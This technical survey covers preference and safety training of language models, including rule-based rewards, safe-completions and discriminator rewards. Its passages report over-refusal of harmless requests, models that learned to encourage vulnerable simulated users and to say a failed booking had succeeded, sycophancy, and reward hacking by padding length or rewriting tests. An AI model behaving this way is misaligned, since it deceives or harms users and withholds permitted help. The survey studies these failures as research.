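Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the 28% gain in Love reactions came while "maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. The gain is also small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 to 1,280 Love reactions per million responses.

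The model's tone became more cheerful, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The classifier had learned when people give hearts as well as what they like. This is another example of the mismatched prompts problem, and comparing only responses from similar points in a conversation might have reduced it.

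Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, but they noticed that the classifier sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, since users seldom reward a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens if some users reward harmful answers. They repeatedly applied KTO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In another setting, where users couldn't see that a booking tool had failed, it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

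Even when only 2% of the users in therapy-like chats rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations before training helped in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler manipulation.

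The experiment made such targeting fairly easy, because the vulnerable users' background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real users may not give such clear cues. But a similar pattern in a real product would be easy to miss, since an average over all users would barely change.

### Sycophancy that begins before preference training

User feedback can't be the only source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. The table shows the averages across these models, with higher percentages meaning more sycophancy.

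| Behaviour | Pretrained | After SFT | After DPO or a similar method | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Validates the user or avoids criticism when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

SFT made the models more willing to defend a correct answer but also caused most of the rise in agreement and validation. Training on preference pairs raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues also scored the training data using a direction in each model's activations that they had linked to sycophancy. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets.

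These models learned from prepared pairs rather than from a reward based on live thumbs data, so the results don't rule out that the thumbs reward contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. They do make it plausible that GPT-4o already tended to flatter users after SFT. If so, a reward that favoured agreeable answers would only have had to strengthen that tendency.

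## Written safety rules applied by a grader model at OpenAI

A developer may want responses that few users would rate highly, such as refusals, so OpenAI has also trained models on written safety rules. During reinforcement learning, a language model grades each response against the rules. In the version that OpenAI published in 2024, the rules covered when to refuse and in what tone. For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI changed the reward to favour as much help as the safety policy allows.

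### From a policy to yes-or-no questions

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) starts from a problem with human rankings. Some annotators who ranked responses about self-harm preferred those with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting this kind of preference can require relabelling the data.

The researchers wrote a policy that sorts requests into three kinds. The model should answer requests for things like malware with a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that it can't help. It should give a soft refusal to people who talk about harming themselves, acknowledging their feelings and encouraging them to seek help. It should comply with all other requests, including harmless ones that involve harmful material, such as a request to classify a hateful post.

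Graders were more accurate on narrow questions than on a whole policy, so Mu and colleagues broke the policy into 21 propositions, such as "Response contains a short apology" and "Uses language that is insulting." The number $\phi_i$ is the grader's probability of answering yes to proposition $i$. Rules then rank the possible combinations of answers. For example, an ideal hard refusal apologises and declines without judging the user, and any response with disallowed content ranks last.

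The total reward adds these numbers, each with a weight $w_i$, to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. When the prompt called for a refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and a response with the disallowed content. For a response $a$ that the rules rank above a response $b$, the loss is

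$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\right)$$

This loss has the same form as SLiC-HF's ranking loss, but it trains only about 20 weights, which takes minutes on a laptop. The researchers used just 518 human-labelled responses to improve the grader's prompts.

### One request and two refusals

Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's letters without getting caught. Reply A is "Sorry, I can't help with that." Reply B is "Only a thief would ask that. I can't help you." A ranks higher under the rules, but the helpfulness model gives B a slightly higher score. The table uses four propositions and invented numbers.

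| | Reply A | Reply B | Weight after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an apology | 0.98 | 0.03 | +0.95 |
| Probability of a refusal | 0.99 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Probability of judgmental language | 0.02 | 0.95 | −0.93 |
| Probability of disallowed content | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| *Score from the rules* | 0.93 | −0.84 | |
| *Score for helpfulness* | 0.20 | 0.50 | |
| *Total reward* | 1.13 | −0.34 | |

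All the weights start at zero, so B leads by 0.30 and the loss is 1.30. The gradient for each weight is B's probability minus A's, and one step of size 1 gives the weights in the last column. A now leads by 1.47, which is more than the required margin of 1, so the loss is zero.

The weight on disallowed content hasn't changed, because the two replies don't differ on it. It has to be fitted using pairs that do, so the synthetic responses need to cover every kind of fault. The real method also multiplies the relevant probabilities to estimate how likely a response is to be ideal, and uses that estimate as another feature. With these four propositions, the product for A is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 0.94, while for B it is about 0.001.

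The ideal responses also serve as demonstrations for SFT. PPO then trains the policy on the total reward. In a test with a smaller model, skipping the safety demonstrations led the model to refuse more harmless requests. Using the demonstrations without the rule-based reward improved safety less than using both.

### Rules compared with human feedback

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. One was trained only on helpfulness data, one also used human safety rankings, and one used the rules. Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which model wrote them. The last column is the F1 score, here the harmonic mean of the other two.

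| Training | No unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human safety rankings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

Training with the rules removed most of the over-refusal that came with human rankings, but the resulting model was less safe. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, flagged 4.8% of its responses to 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, compared with 1.2% for the model trained on human rankings. F1 weights over-refusal and unsafe responses equally, so a developer who cares more about unsafe responses could reasonably choose the model trained on human rankings. The rules' F1 lead over helpfulness training alone is only about 1.2 standard errors.

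The researchers had to fix the human baseline before the comparison because the first model trained on the human rankings refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in its data came with a refusal that annotators had ranked low, so the reward model was trained mostly on examples in which refusing was a good response. Safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training set, but this was enough to cause these refusals. The researchers added low-ranked refusals by hand and trained again. Rules directly lower the reward for refusing a harmless request, whatever the balance of examples.

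### Larger graders and fewer refusals

The quality of the reward depends on the grader. Mu and colleagues checked graders of four sizes against the 518 labelled responses. They also measured how often the total reward was higher for a worse response than for the ideal one.

| Training compute, relative to the largest | Accuracy on propositions | Ranking errors, hard refusals | Ranking errors, harmless requests |
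|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 44% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| 0.1% | 68% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| 0.5% | 75% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 94% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The smallest grader was less accurate than chance at judging the propositions but still ranked most hard refusals correctly. This is probably because fitting the weights can give little weight to uninformative answers and reverse the sign of the weight on answers that are consistently wrong.

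Ranking errors were most common on harmless requests, and this affected how often the trained policies over-refused. Over-refusal fell as the grader got larger, while safety stayed about the same. A weak grader can apparently teach a model to refuse, but not to recognize when refusal is unnecessary. Even the largest grader was only 83% accurate at judging whether a response fully answered the request, its lowest score on any proposition.

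### Teaching the policy the rules themselves

A model trained with rule-based rewards never reads the rules and has to infer them from scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the rules' text directly to models such as o1, which reason step by step before they answer. Developers first train the model to be helpful. They then put the relevant safety policy in its prompt, record its reasoning and answer, and delete the policy from the prompt. SFT on these examples trains the model to recall the policy without seeing it. In the second stage, a grader that can read the policy supplies the reward.

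OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) better than GPT-4o and other leading models, and was also better at answering harmless questions. These models differ in far more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested a version of the method on six small open models, using reasoning written by larger ones. The trained models still gave unsafe responses, though many of the prompts that led to them also led to safe responses in more than half of eight attempts. The unsafe responses also had internal vectors closer to those of the original model. Choosing the response out of eight that was least like the original model cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests, but lowered scores on mathematics by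 about 8% and on general knowledge by about 11%. The results suggest that the original model's unsafe behaviour persists after training, at least in small models that learn from a different model's reasoning.

### Rewarding the safest useful answer

Deliberative alignment, as OpenAI first used it, still taught the model to either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small change in wording can change which one the model does. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when asked how to set off a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance, but refused outright when the request for the same details sounded slightly more suspicious. Such requests are dual-use, meaning the answer could serve harmless or harmful purposes and the wording doesn't show which the user intends.

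Safe-completion training keeps the two stages of deliberative alignment. The demonstrations in the SFT stage now show three kinds of response:

- a direct answer, when the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which gives general information without operational detail
- a refusal with a short reason and safe alternatives

In the second stage, one model scores the response's safety, $s$, and another its helpfulness, $h$. Both scores run from 0 to 1. A response that fully follows the policy has $s = 1$, a severe violation has $s = 0$, and minor violations fall in between. The reward is

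$$r = h \cdot s$$

If a user asks about the methods car thieves use, OpenAI's policy allows the model to answer only in broad terms. A simple refuse-or-comply reward gives 1 if the model's decision matches the label on the request and 0 otherwise. The scores in the table are invented.

| Reply | Reward if the label is "refuse" | Reward if the label is "comply" | $h$ | $s$ | $h \cdot s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
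| Full instructions | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Flat refusal | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Overview without instructions | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The overview and the full instructions get the same score under either label, low for "refuse" and high for "comply". The product gives the overview a clearly higher score and doesn't require a label on the request.

Multiplying also limits how much usefulness can raise a harmful answer's reward. The derivative of $r$ with respect to $h$ is $s$, so extra helpfulness adds nothing to the reward when $s$ is 0. If the reward were $h + s$, a perfectly useful but severely harmful answer would score 1.0, almost as much as the flat refusal's 1.1.

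Under this product, a flat refusal gets very little reward even when refusing is right. Yuan and colleagues therefore count indirect help as part of $h$. A refusal that includes an explanation and suggests a legal alternative might score 0.5, so training encourages the policy to write one.

### Safety, severity and helpfulness in the controlled tests

Yuan and colleagues trained two models the same way as OpenAI's o4-mini, changing only the safety method. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. Among safe responses, it was slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use requests, and it scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on malicious ones, on a four-point scale.

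That last gain is partly due to the scale, which scores a flat refusal 1 and a useful alternative up to 3. Training also rewarded useful alternatives over flat refusals. The two averages cover different sets of responses, because each includes only safe ones.

Human reviewers give more independent evidence because they used their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy. They compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found its response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. They also rated a third fewer of its responses as clearly unsafe.

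A grader that hadn't seen the policy also rated the safe-completion model's unsafe responses as less harmful. The shift remained when Yuan and colleagues counted all responses, so it can't be explained only by the model adding minor failures. In one category, malicious requests about illegal activity, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe, though the researchers think the extra failures were probably minor. Rewarding a model for useful answers may sometimes lead it to say too much to someone who means harm.

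On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the two controlled models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. The released models differed much more. Of the unsafe responses from GPT-5's reasoning version, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, so its safety training may explain only part of that difference.

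### Over-refusal and the tests for it

A yes-or-no label on a request leaves no good option for dual-use subjects such as virology. According to Yuan and colleagues, policy writers must either block legitimate questions or accept that some answers will be dangerous.

A binary label on the response can also cause over-refusal if nothing in the reward favours answering. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes an experiment with Qwen3-4B in which safe responses received a reward of 1 and all others received 0. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Most of those refusals were appropriate, because the test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones. But to reach 96.6% overall, the model must also have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts.

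The researchers then added a helpfulness score and capped the reward for refusals at −5 and for unsafe responses at −10. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%. WildGuard, an outside safety classifier, rated 98.1% of the new model's responses as safe, but a larger Qwen model rated only 86.5% as safe.

Developers commonly measure over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) gives the example "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. XSTest may now be too easy. In the experiments with written rules, the model trained on human rankings refused under 5% of the XSTest questions but about 15% of a set that also included real conversations.

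In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two open chat models with GRPO, using rewards from Jev, a commercial classifier that returns the probability of a safety label. The rewards penalised harmful responses to harmful prompts and refusals of other prompts. Over two runs, Qwen2.5-7B's refusals on XSTest rose from 8% to 10% and 21%. They rose much more on OR-Bench-Hard, a harder test with 1,319 harmless but borderline prompts, from 18% to 48% and 77%. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 29% to 26% and 16%. Adding a reward for helpfulness didn't reliably prevent excessive refusals, and one Qwen run still refused 70% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts.

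Other groups have tried more elaborate rewards. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a reward in the style of rule-based rewards. On a sensitive but acceptable prompt, a safe response earns 0.5 and answering earns another 1.0, so a refusal gets a third of the maximum. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) studies models that also handle images. Its reward is a weighted sum of safety, helpfulness and efficiency, minus a penalty for over-refusal. With nearly equal weights on safety and over-refusal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying unsafely, so the researchers made the safety weight much larger. Multiplying the scores, as OpenAI does, avoids choosing those weights, although somebody still has to decide how quickly $s$ should fall as a violation gets worse.

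*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rewards separate parts of a model's reasoning. The model learns to explore the risky interpretations of a request and then return to a safe answer. Rewarding only the final outcome wasn't enough to teach one model both skills.

### Errors that graders share

OpenAI hasn't published the accuracy of the graders it used to train GPT-5. Its closest figures are for graders that moderate content. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the grader had to label each text under several policies at once. Safety Reasoner, the company's internal tool, labeled 52.2% of texts correctly under every policy, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 did so for 43.2%. The test is strict because a grader that was right 94% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent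 errors, would get all ten right for only 54% of texts.

OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform a model that reasons from the written policy. But OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company can revise Safety Reasoner's written policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. Safety Reasoner still depends on human labels, because OpenAI trained it by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements.

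Average accuracy doesn't show whether a policy will learn to exploit a grader's mistakes. Lee and colleagues used a second classifier to track harmful responses that Jev confidently passed as safe. When the reward was the probability that the response was safe, these misses became less common in all 11 runs, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. When the researchers rounded that probability to 0 or 1, the misses rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs they tried, both on Llama.

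Rounding also discards most of the training signal. GRPO compares eight responses to the same prompt and gets no training signal if all eight have the same reward. On harmful prompts, this happened in 92% of groups with the rounded reward and in 70–75% with the unrounded probability. This difference is a practical argument for graded scores like OpenAI's $s$, although Lee and colleagues didn't test that reward.

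A second grader may not catch the first one's mistakes. Of 267 responses that people labelled harmful, Jev confidently passed 30. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30, about five times as many as expected if the two classifiers' errors were independent. In a later check of the trained models' responses, two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one of ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. But the policy and its graders can't be more exact than the idea of harm behind them, and the two people who labelled this second set often disagreed. They did not both label any of the ten responses harmful.

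### Who decides what the rules say

Mu and colleagues assume that the "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed on a policy, and do not address how they should reach agreement. In practice, the developer makes the final choice. For safe completions, OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity as well as its reward. The model was previously supposed to refuse requests for advice on wrongdoing, but the test is now whether the response would make harm materially easier. The model should still refuse a user who states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

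For an October 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI worked with more than 170 outside mental health experts on recognising and responding to distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* reports that this work led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. The experts advised on that behaviour, but OpenAI chose the standard and measured the result.

The rules can differ between users. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes training the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Refusals then depend on both the written policy and whatever system flags users, and a person flagged by mistake would be refused more often.

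*On deliberative alignment*, a LessWrong essay, objects to using a model to judge its own outputs and warns that models may learn only to avoid technically breaking the rules. The results on shared errors support the first objection, since even graders from different developers missed many of the same responses. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* raises the question of authority, since a model follows its developer's specification first, then the instructions of the business using it, and then the user's. This order matters little while the rules mostly settle borderline requests for erotica, but it will matter much more if AI systems take on large roles in the economy and the military.

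## A classifier that separates demonstrations from the model's own answers

A developer who has demonstrations but no rules, ratings or rankings can still build a second-stage loss. The developer trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own responses, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for responses that the classifier classifies as demonstrations. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, applied a version called PARED to a model already trained with SFT on the same demonstrations. The model's win rate against the original model rose from 79.0% to 85.8%.

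Ho and Ermon introduced this approach, called adversarial imitation, for control tasks in 2016. They built on networks trained to generate images that a discriminator misclassifies as real. The approach can add to SFT because the discriminator also evaluates the model's own responses, while the SFT loss covers only the demonstrations.

### The discriminator and its eight features

GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, although the paper's title refers to humans. It answered 2,000 prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, once for an adult and once for a child aged about 9 to 13, which gave 4,000 demonstrations. Its instructions were to help adults wherever that was reasonably safe and to refuse children's requests when in doubt. The model being trained was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and a short label in its prompt indicated the audience. Each audience had its own discriminator.

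PARED's discriminator doesn't read the response. It receives eight numbers, written $\phi(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, which Gemma 3 27B gives on a scale of 1 to 10, each divided by 10
- the shares of five topics, which a statistical method infers from the words in the response
- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all. If $D$ is its probability that a response is a demonstration, $\mu$ the distribution of demonstrations and $\pi$ the policy, fitting maximises

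$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mu}\left[\log D(\phi(x,y))\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \pi}\left[\log\left(1 - D(\phi(x,y))\right)\right]$$

This is binary cross-entropy with the sign reversed. The label is 1 for a demonstration and 0 for one of the model's responses, so nobody has to judge which response is better. PARED still uses judgements of quality, because two of its features are a grader's scores, and the demonstrations only determine how much weight each score gets.

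The reward is $r(x,y) = \log D(\phi(x,y))$. The policy maximises the average reward minus the usual KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.01$ and the model from the start of this stage as the reference. Wiliński and colleagues used GRPO with four responses per prompt. After a short warm-up, the training program refits the discriminator on each new batch before computing the rewards. Each fit gives half the weight to the initial data and half to responses from the last 30 steps and their matching demonstrations.

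### One response through the score

The paper gives some of the coefficients of one adult discriminator, fitted before reinforcement learning began. Suppose an adult asks for advice, and the grader gives the model's response 8 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness. The table shows the discriminator's scores for this response at 574 tokens and at 1,480, as if the model had padded it without changing either grade. The value for the remaining terms is invented and is the same at both lengths.

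| Term | Coefficient | At 574 tokens | At 1,480 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +2.57 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Length squared | +2.75 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Helpfulness × length | −1.78 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Harmlessness × length | +2.68 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| All other terms | | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| *Sum* | | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| *Probability of being a demonstration* | | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| *Reward* | | −0.69 | −0.06 |

Padding alone brings the reward close to its maximum of zero.

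### The length shortcut

When Wiliński and colleagues kept this discriminator frozen during reinforcement learning, the SFT model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator's AUC was 0.076, meaning the model's responses outscored real demonstrations in about 92% of comparisons. But the model's win rate against the original Qwen fell from 79.0% after SFT to 58.1%.

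Refitting largely removed the shortcut. Once the model writes long responses, length no longer distinguishes the demonstrations from its own answers, so the next fit changes the coefficients. With refitting, the average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the win rate reached 85.8%.

Leaving length out of the features worked almost as well. Without that feature, the SFT model reached 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with refitting, so refitting mattered mainly because the discriminator had a feature that was easy to exploit. The problem was also easy to trace because the discriminator used a short list of named features, whereas one that takes whole texts as input has no coefficient for length that a developer could check.

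### Results with 4,000 demonstrations

Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's responses with the original Qwen's on 400 new prompts per audience, judging every pair in both orders. Pairs where its choice changed with the order counted as ties and were left out of the win rate. The "direct reward" is the average of the same helpfulness and harmlessness scores that PARED uses, without a discriminator.

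| Training | Adult | Child | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 47.3% | 46.9% |
| Direct reward | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| PARED | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| SFT, then direct reward | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
| SFT, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |

The original Qwen already followed instructions, so the rows without SFT show what happens without SFT on these particular demonstrations.

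Without SFT, the discriminator gave no improvement over the direct reward. After SFT, PARED improved the model, while the direct reward made it worse. The scoring instructions may explain this, because under them a refusal gets only 1 or 2 for helpfulness, whatever the request. A flat refusal that scores 1 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness has a direct reward of 0.55, which is lower than the 0.60 for a risky answer that scores 9 and 3. In the demonstrations for children, low helpfulness with high harmlessness is common, so a discriminator can learn to favour that combination.

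PARED's gain over SFT alone is more than three standard errors, so sampling error in the test is unlikely to explain it. Its lead over SFT followed by DPO is borderline, at about 1.9 standard errors, and the DPO run was much shorter, at 250 steps compared with 1,250. These calculations don't account for variation between training runs.

### Whether SFT should come first

Wiliński and colleagues also tried 500 demonstrations, a different model (Gemma 3 4B), and a different set of prompts (UltraFeedback) with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows win rates against each original model.

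| Setting | SFT | PARED | SFT, then PARED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4,000 demonstrations | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| The same, without the length feature | 79.0% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Qwen, 500 demonstrations | 57.9% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| Gemma, 4,000 demonstrations | 50.1% | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen on UltraFeedback, 4,000 demonstrations | 56.1% | 71.7% | 66.6% |

Starting with SFT clearly helped in the first and fourth rows. It made little or no difference in the second and third, and on UltraFeedback the model without SFT scored higher, though the margins of error overlap. The second row is the most surprising, because dropping one feature raised the score of PARED without SFT by more than 12 points and removed the advantage of starting with SFT. The second row's results come from a separate round of judging, but that probably matters little, because an SFT model judged in both rounds scored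 57.9% and 58.0%.

With 500 demonstrations, PARED did better than SFT overall, probably because learning eight features takes less data than learning the wording of a response. PARED did much better than SFT for adults (68.2% against 46.9%) but worse for children (60.8% against 68.6%).

The Gemma results weaken the case for the discriminator. The gain after SFT came from the child audience, and the direct reward did much better than PARED, reaching 75.9% after SFT and 68.4% without it. Learning to weigh the two scores helped the other model after SFT, but maximising them worked better for Gemma.

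*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason for starting with SFT. Its method, GAD, trains a smaller model to imitate GPT-5-Chat. If the two models write very differently at first, the discriminator tells their answers apart too easily to give useful feedback. Skipping the initial SFT lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's final score from 50.8 to 49.7, where 50 means the judge rated its answers as highly as the reference answers. SFT alone scored 49.2.

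### Why a high AUC helped little in reranking

A discriminator can also choose among finished responses. Wiliński and colleagues fitted new discriminators to separate the GPT-5.1 demonstrations from responses by GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model. On held-out data, the AUC was 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. They then had GPT-OSS-20B write 16 responses to each prompt and compared the highest-scoring response with a random one of the others. Excluding ties, the highest-scoring response won only 58.2% of the comparisons. For adults it won 54.1%, which is not clearly above chance.

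The two numbers measure different abilities. The AUC compares responses from two different models, while reranking compares 16 responses that one model gave to the same prompt. Suppose every demonstration had 600 tokens and every GPT-OSS-20B response had 400. A classifier that used only length would then have a perfect AUC of 1, but it would give all 16 candidates the same score and the choice among them would be random.

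In a control test, GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of responses, one with the demonstration instructions and one with neutral instructions. The AUC was only 0.68, so much of the original separation seems to reflect which model wrote the text. The 16 candidates were also too similar to offer much choice, even though the researchers had varied the instructions and the sampling randomness.

### Discriminators that read more

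GAD's discriminator takes the prompt and the complete response as input. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO, in which a critic compares an expert's answer with the model's and can output a tie. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) presents VARL, which adds a correctness check to the discriminator. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) presents RAL, which has no such check and whose discriminator receives the final answer but not the reasoning that led to it.

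| Method | What the discriminator sees | Correctness check | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARED | Eight numbers | No | $\log D$ |
| GAD | Prompt and response | No | The discriminator's raw score |
| RARO | Question and both answers | No | 1 if the critic picks the model's answer, 0.6 for a tie |
| VARL | Chosen parts of the output, or a summary | Yes | $D$ if the output is correct, otherwise 0 |
| RAL | Prompt and final answer | No | $D$ |

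A discriminator that reads the whole text can detect faults that nobody listed in advance, but it can also rely on more shortcuts. When Damani and colleagues gave theirs complete stories, it relied heavily on length, and the model's stories swung between longer and shorter during training. Training was steadier when the discriminator was given summaries of plot, style and tone instead. In the GAD experiments, the model exploited a frozen discriminator by writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps. Ye and colleagues report no such exploitation when the discriminator kept learning, but their 7-billion-parameter model still averaged 414 tokens on the main test, up from 345 before training and above GPT-5-Chat's 329. Some of its gain could come from a judge that favors longer answers.

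VARL uses $D$ rather than $\log D$ as its reward because of its correctness check. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so with $\log D$ a correct answer with $D = 0.5$ would get a reward of −0.69 and a wrong one would get 0, and training would favour wrong answers. With $D$ as the reward, a model that repaired faulty programs improved from 50% to 65% correct while keeping its edits about as small as human ones. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy.

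The check and the discriminator can also compensate for each other's flaws. In one task, the model could pass the check by rewriting the test instead of solving an arithmetic puzzle. Models trained on the check alone after SFT cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. VARL reduced this to 1%, although a tenth of its demonstrations contained the same cheat.

Bou and colleagues found that a discriminator can sometimes replace the check. The table shows accuracy on new problems. RAL trained for longer than the model that used the check, because it also had to learn its reward.

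| Task | SFT | Reinforcement learning with a correctness check | RAL with its best discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code | 44.9% | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Chemical formulas | 94.5% | 67.9% | 81.6% |

Larger discriminators generally worked better, and the last two results in the RAL column needed one with 32 billion parameters. These tasks suit the method because their reference answers are always correct and allow little variation in style. Plain SFT still performed best on the chemical formulas.

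Bou and colleagues then trained a model to write abstracts for medical research grants from the title alone. Biomedical experts shown a real and a generated abstract mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. Each figure has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the rise could be chance. The rise was much clearer with five language-model judges, from at most 4% to 35%. The abstracts written after training also supported their hypotheses with preliminary findings, which the model must have invented because it had only a title. Real abstracts contain findings, so a discriminator that can't check them rewards any that look plausible.

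### When the two sources match

The best possible discriminator gives a response the probability

$$D^*(z) = \frac{q_\mu(z)}{q_\mu(z) + q_\pi(z)}$$

where $q_\mu(z)$ and $q_\pi(z)$ are the probabilities of the features $z$ among demonstrations and among the model's responses. When the two distributions match, $D^*$ is 0.5 everywhere. Every response then earns the same reward, −0.69 in PARED, and there is nothing left to learn from it.

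A real discriminator is trained on a limited sample, so its probabilities will scatter slightly around 0.5. GRPO can turn this noise into full-sized updates, because it usually divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with probabilities of 0.501, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.499 get weights of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as four with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Cai and colleagues removed this division from RARO.

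They also had the critic compare each answer with an expert's, because a critic that sees one answer at a time ends up guessing once the model is as good as the expert, and its guesses make the reward erratic. When the critic could declare a tie, it settled on that option in about 70% of cases. Removing the tie option lowered accuracy on a mathematics test from 41.3% to 38.6%. Removing the store of old answers lowered it further, to 35.4%, because the model could return to tricks that the critic no longer recognized.

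*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) adds old responses to GAD. The paper shows that the ideal GAD score for a response is the logarithm of a ratio, the teacher's probability of giving that response divided by the student's, plus a constant. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%. If the student does the reverse, A scores 2.77 higher than B. The gap is 1.39 when the student gives each answer half the time and zero when it matches the teacher.

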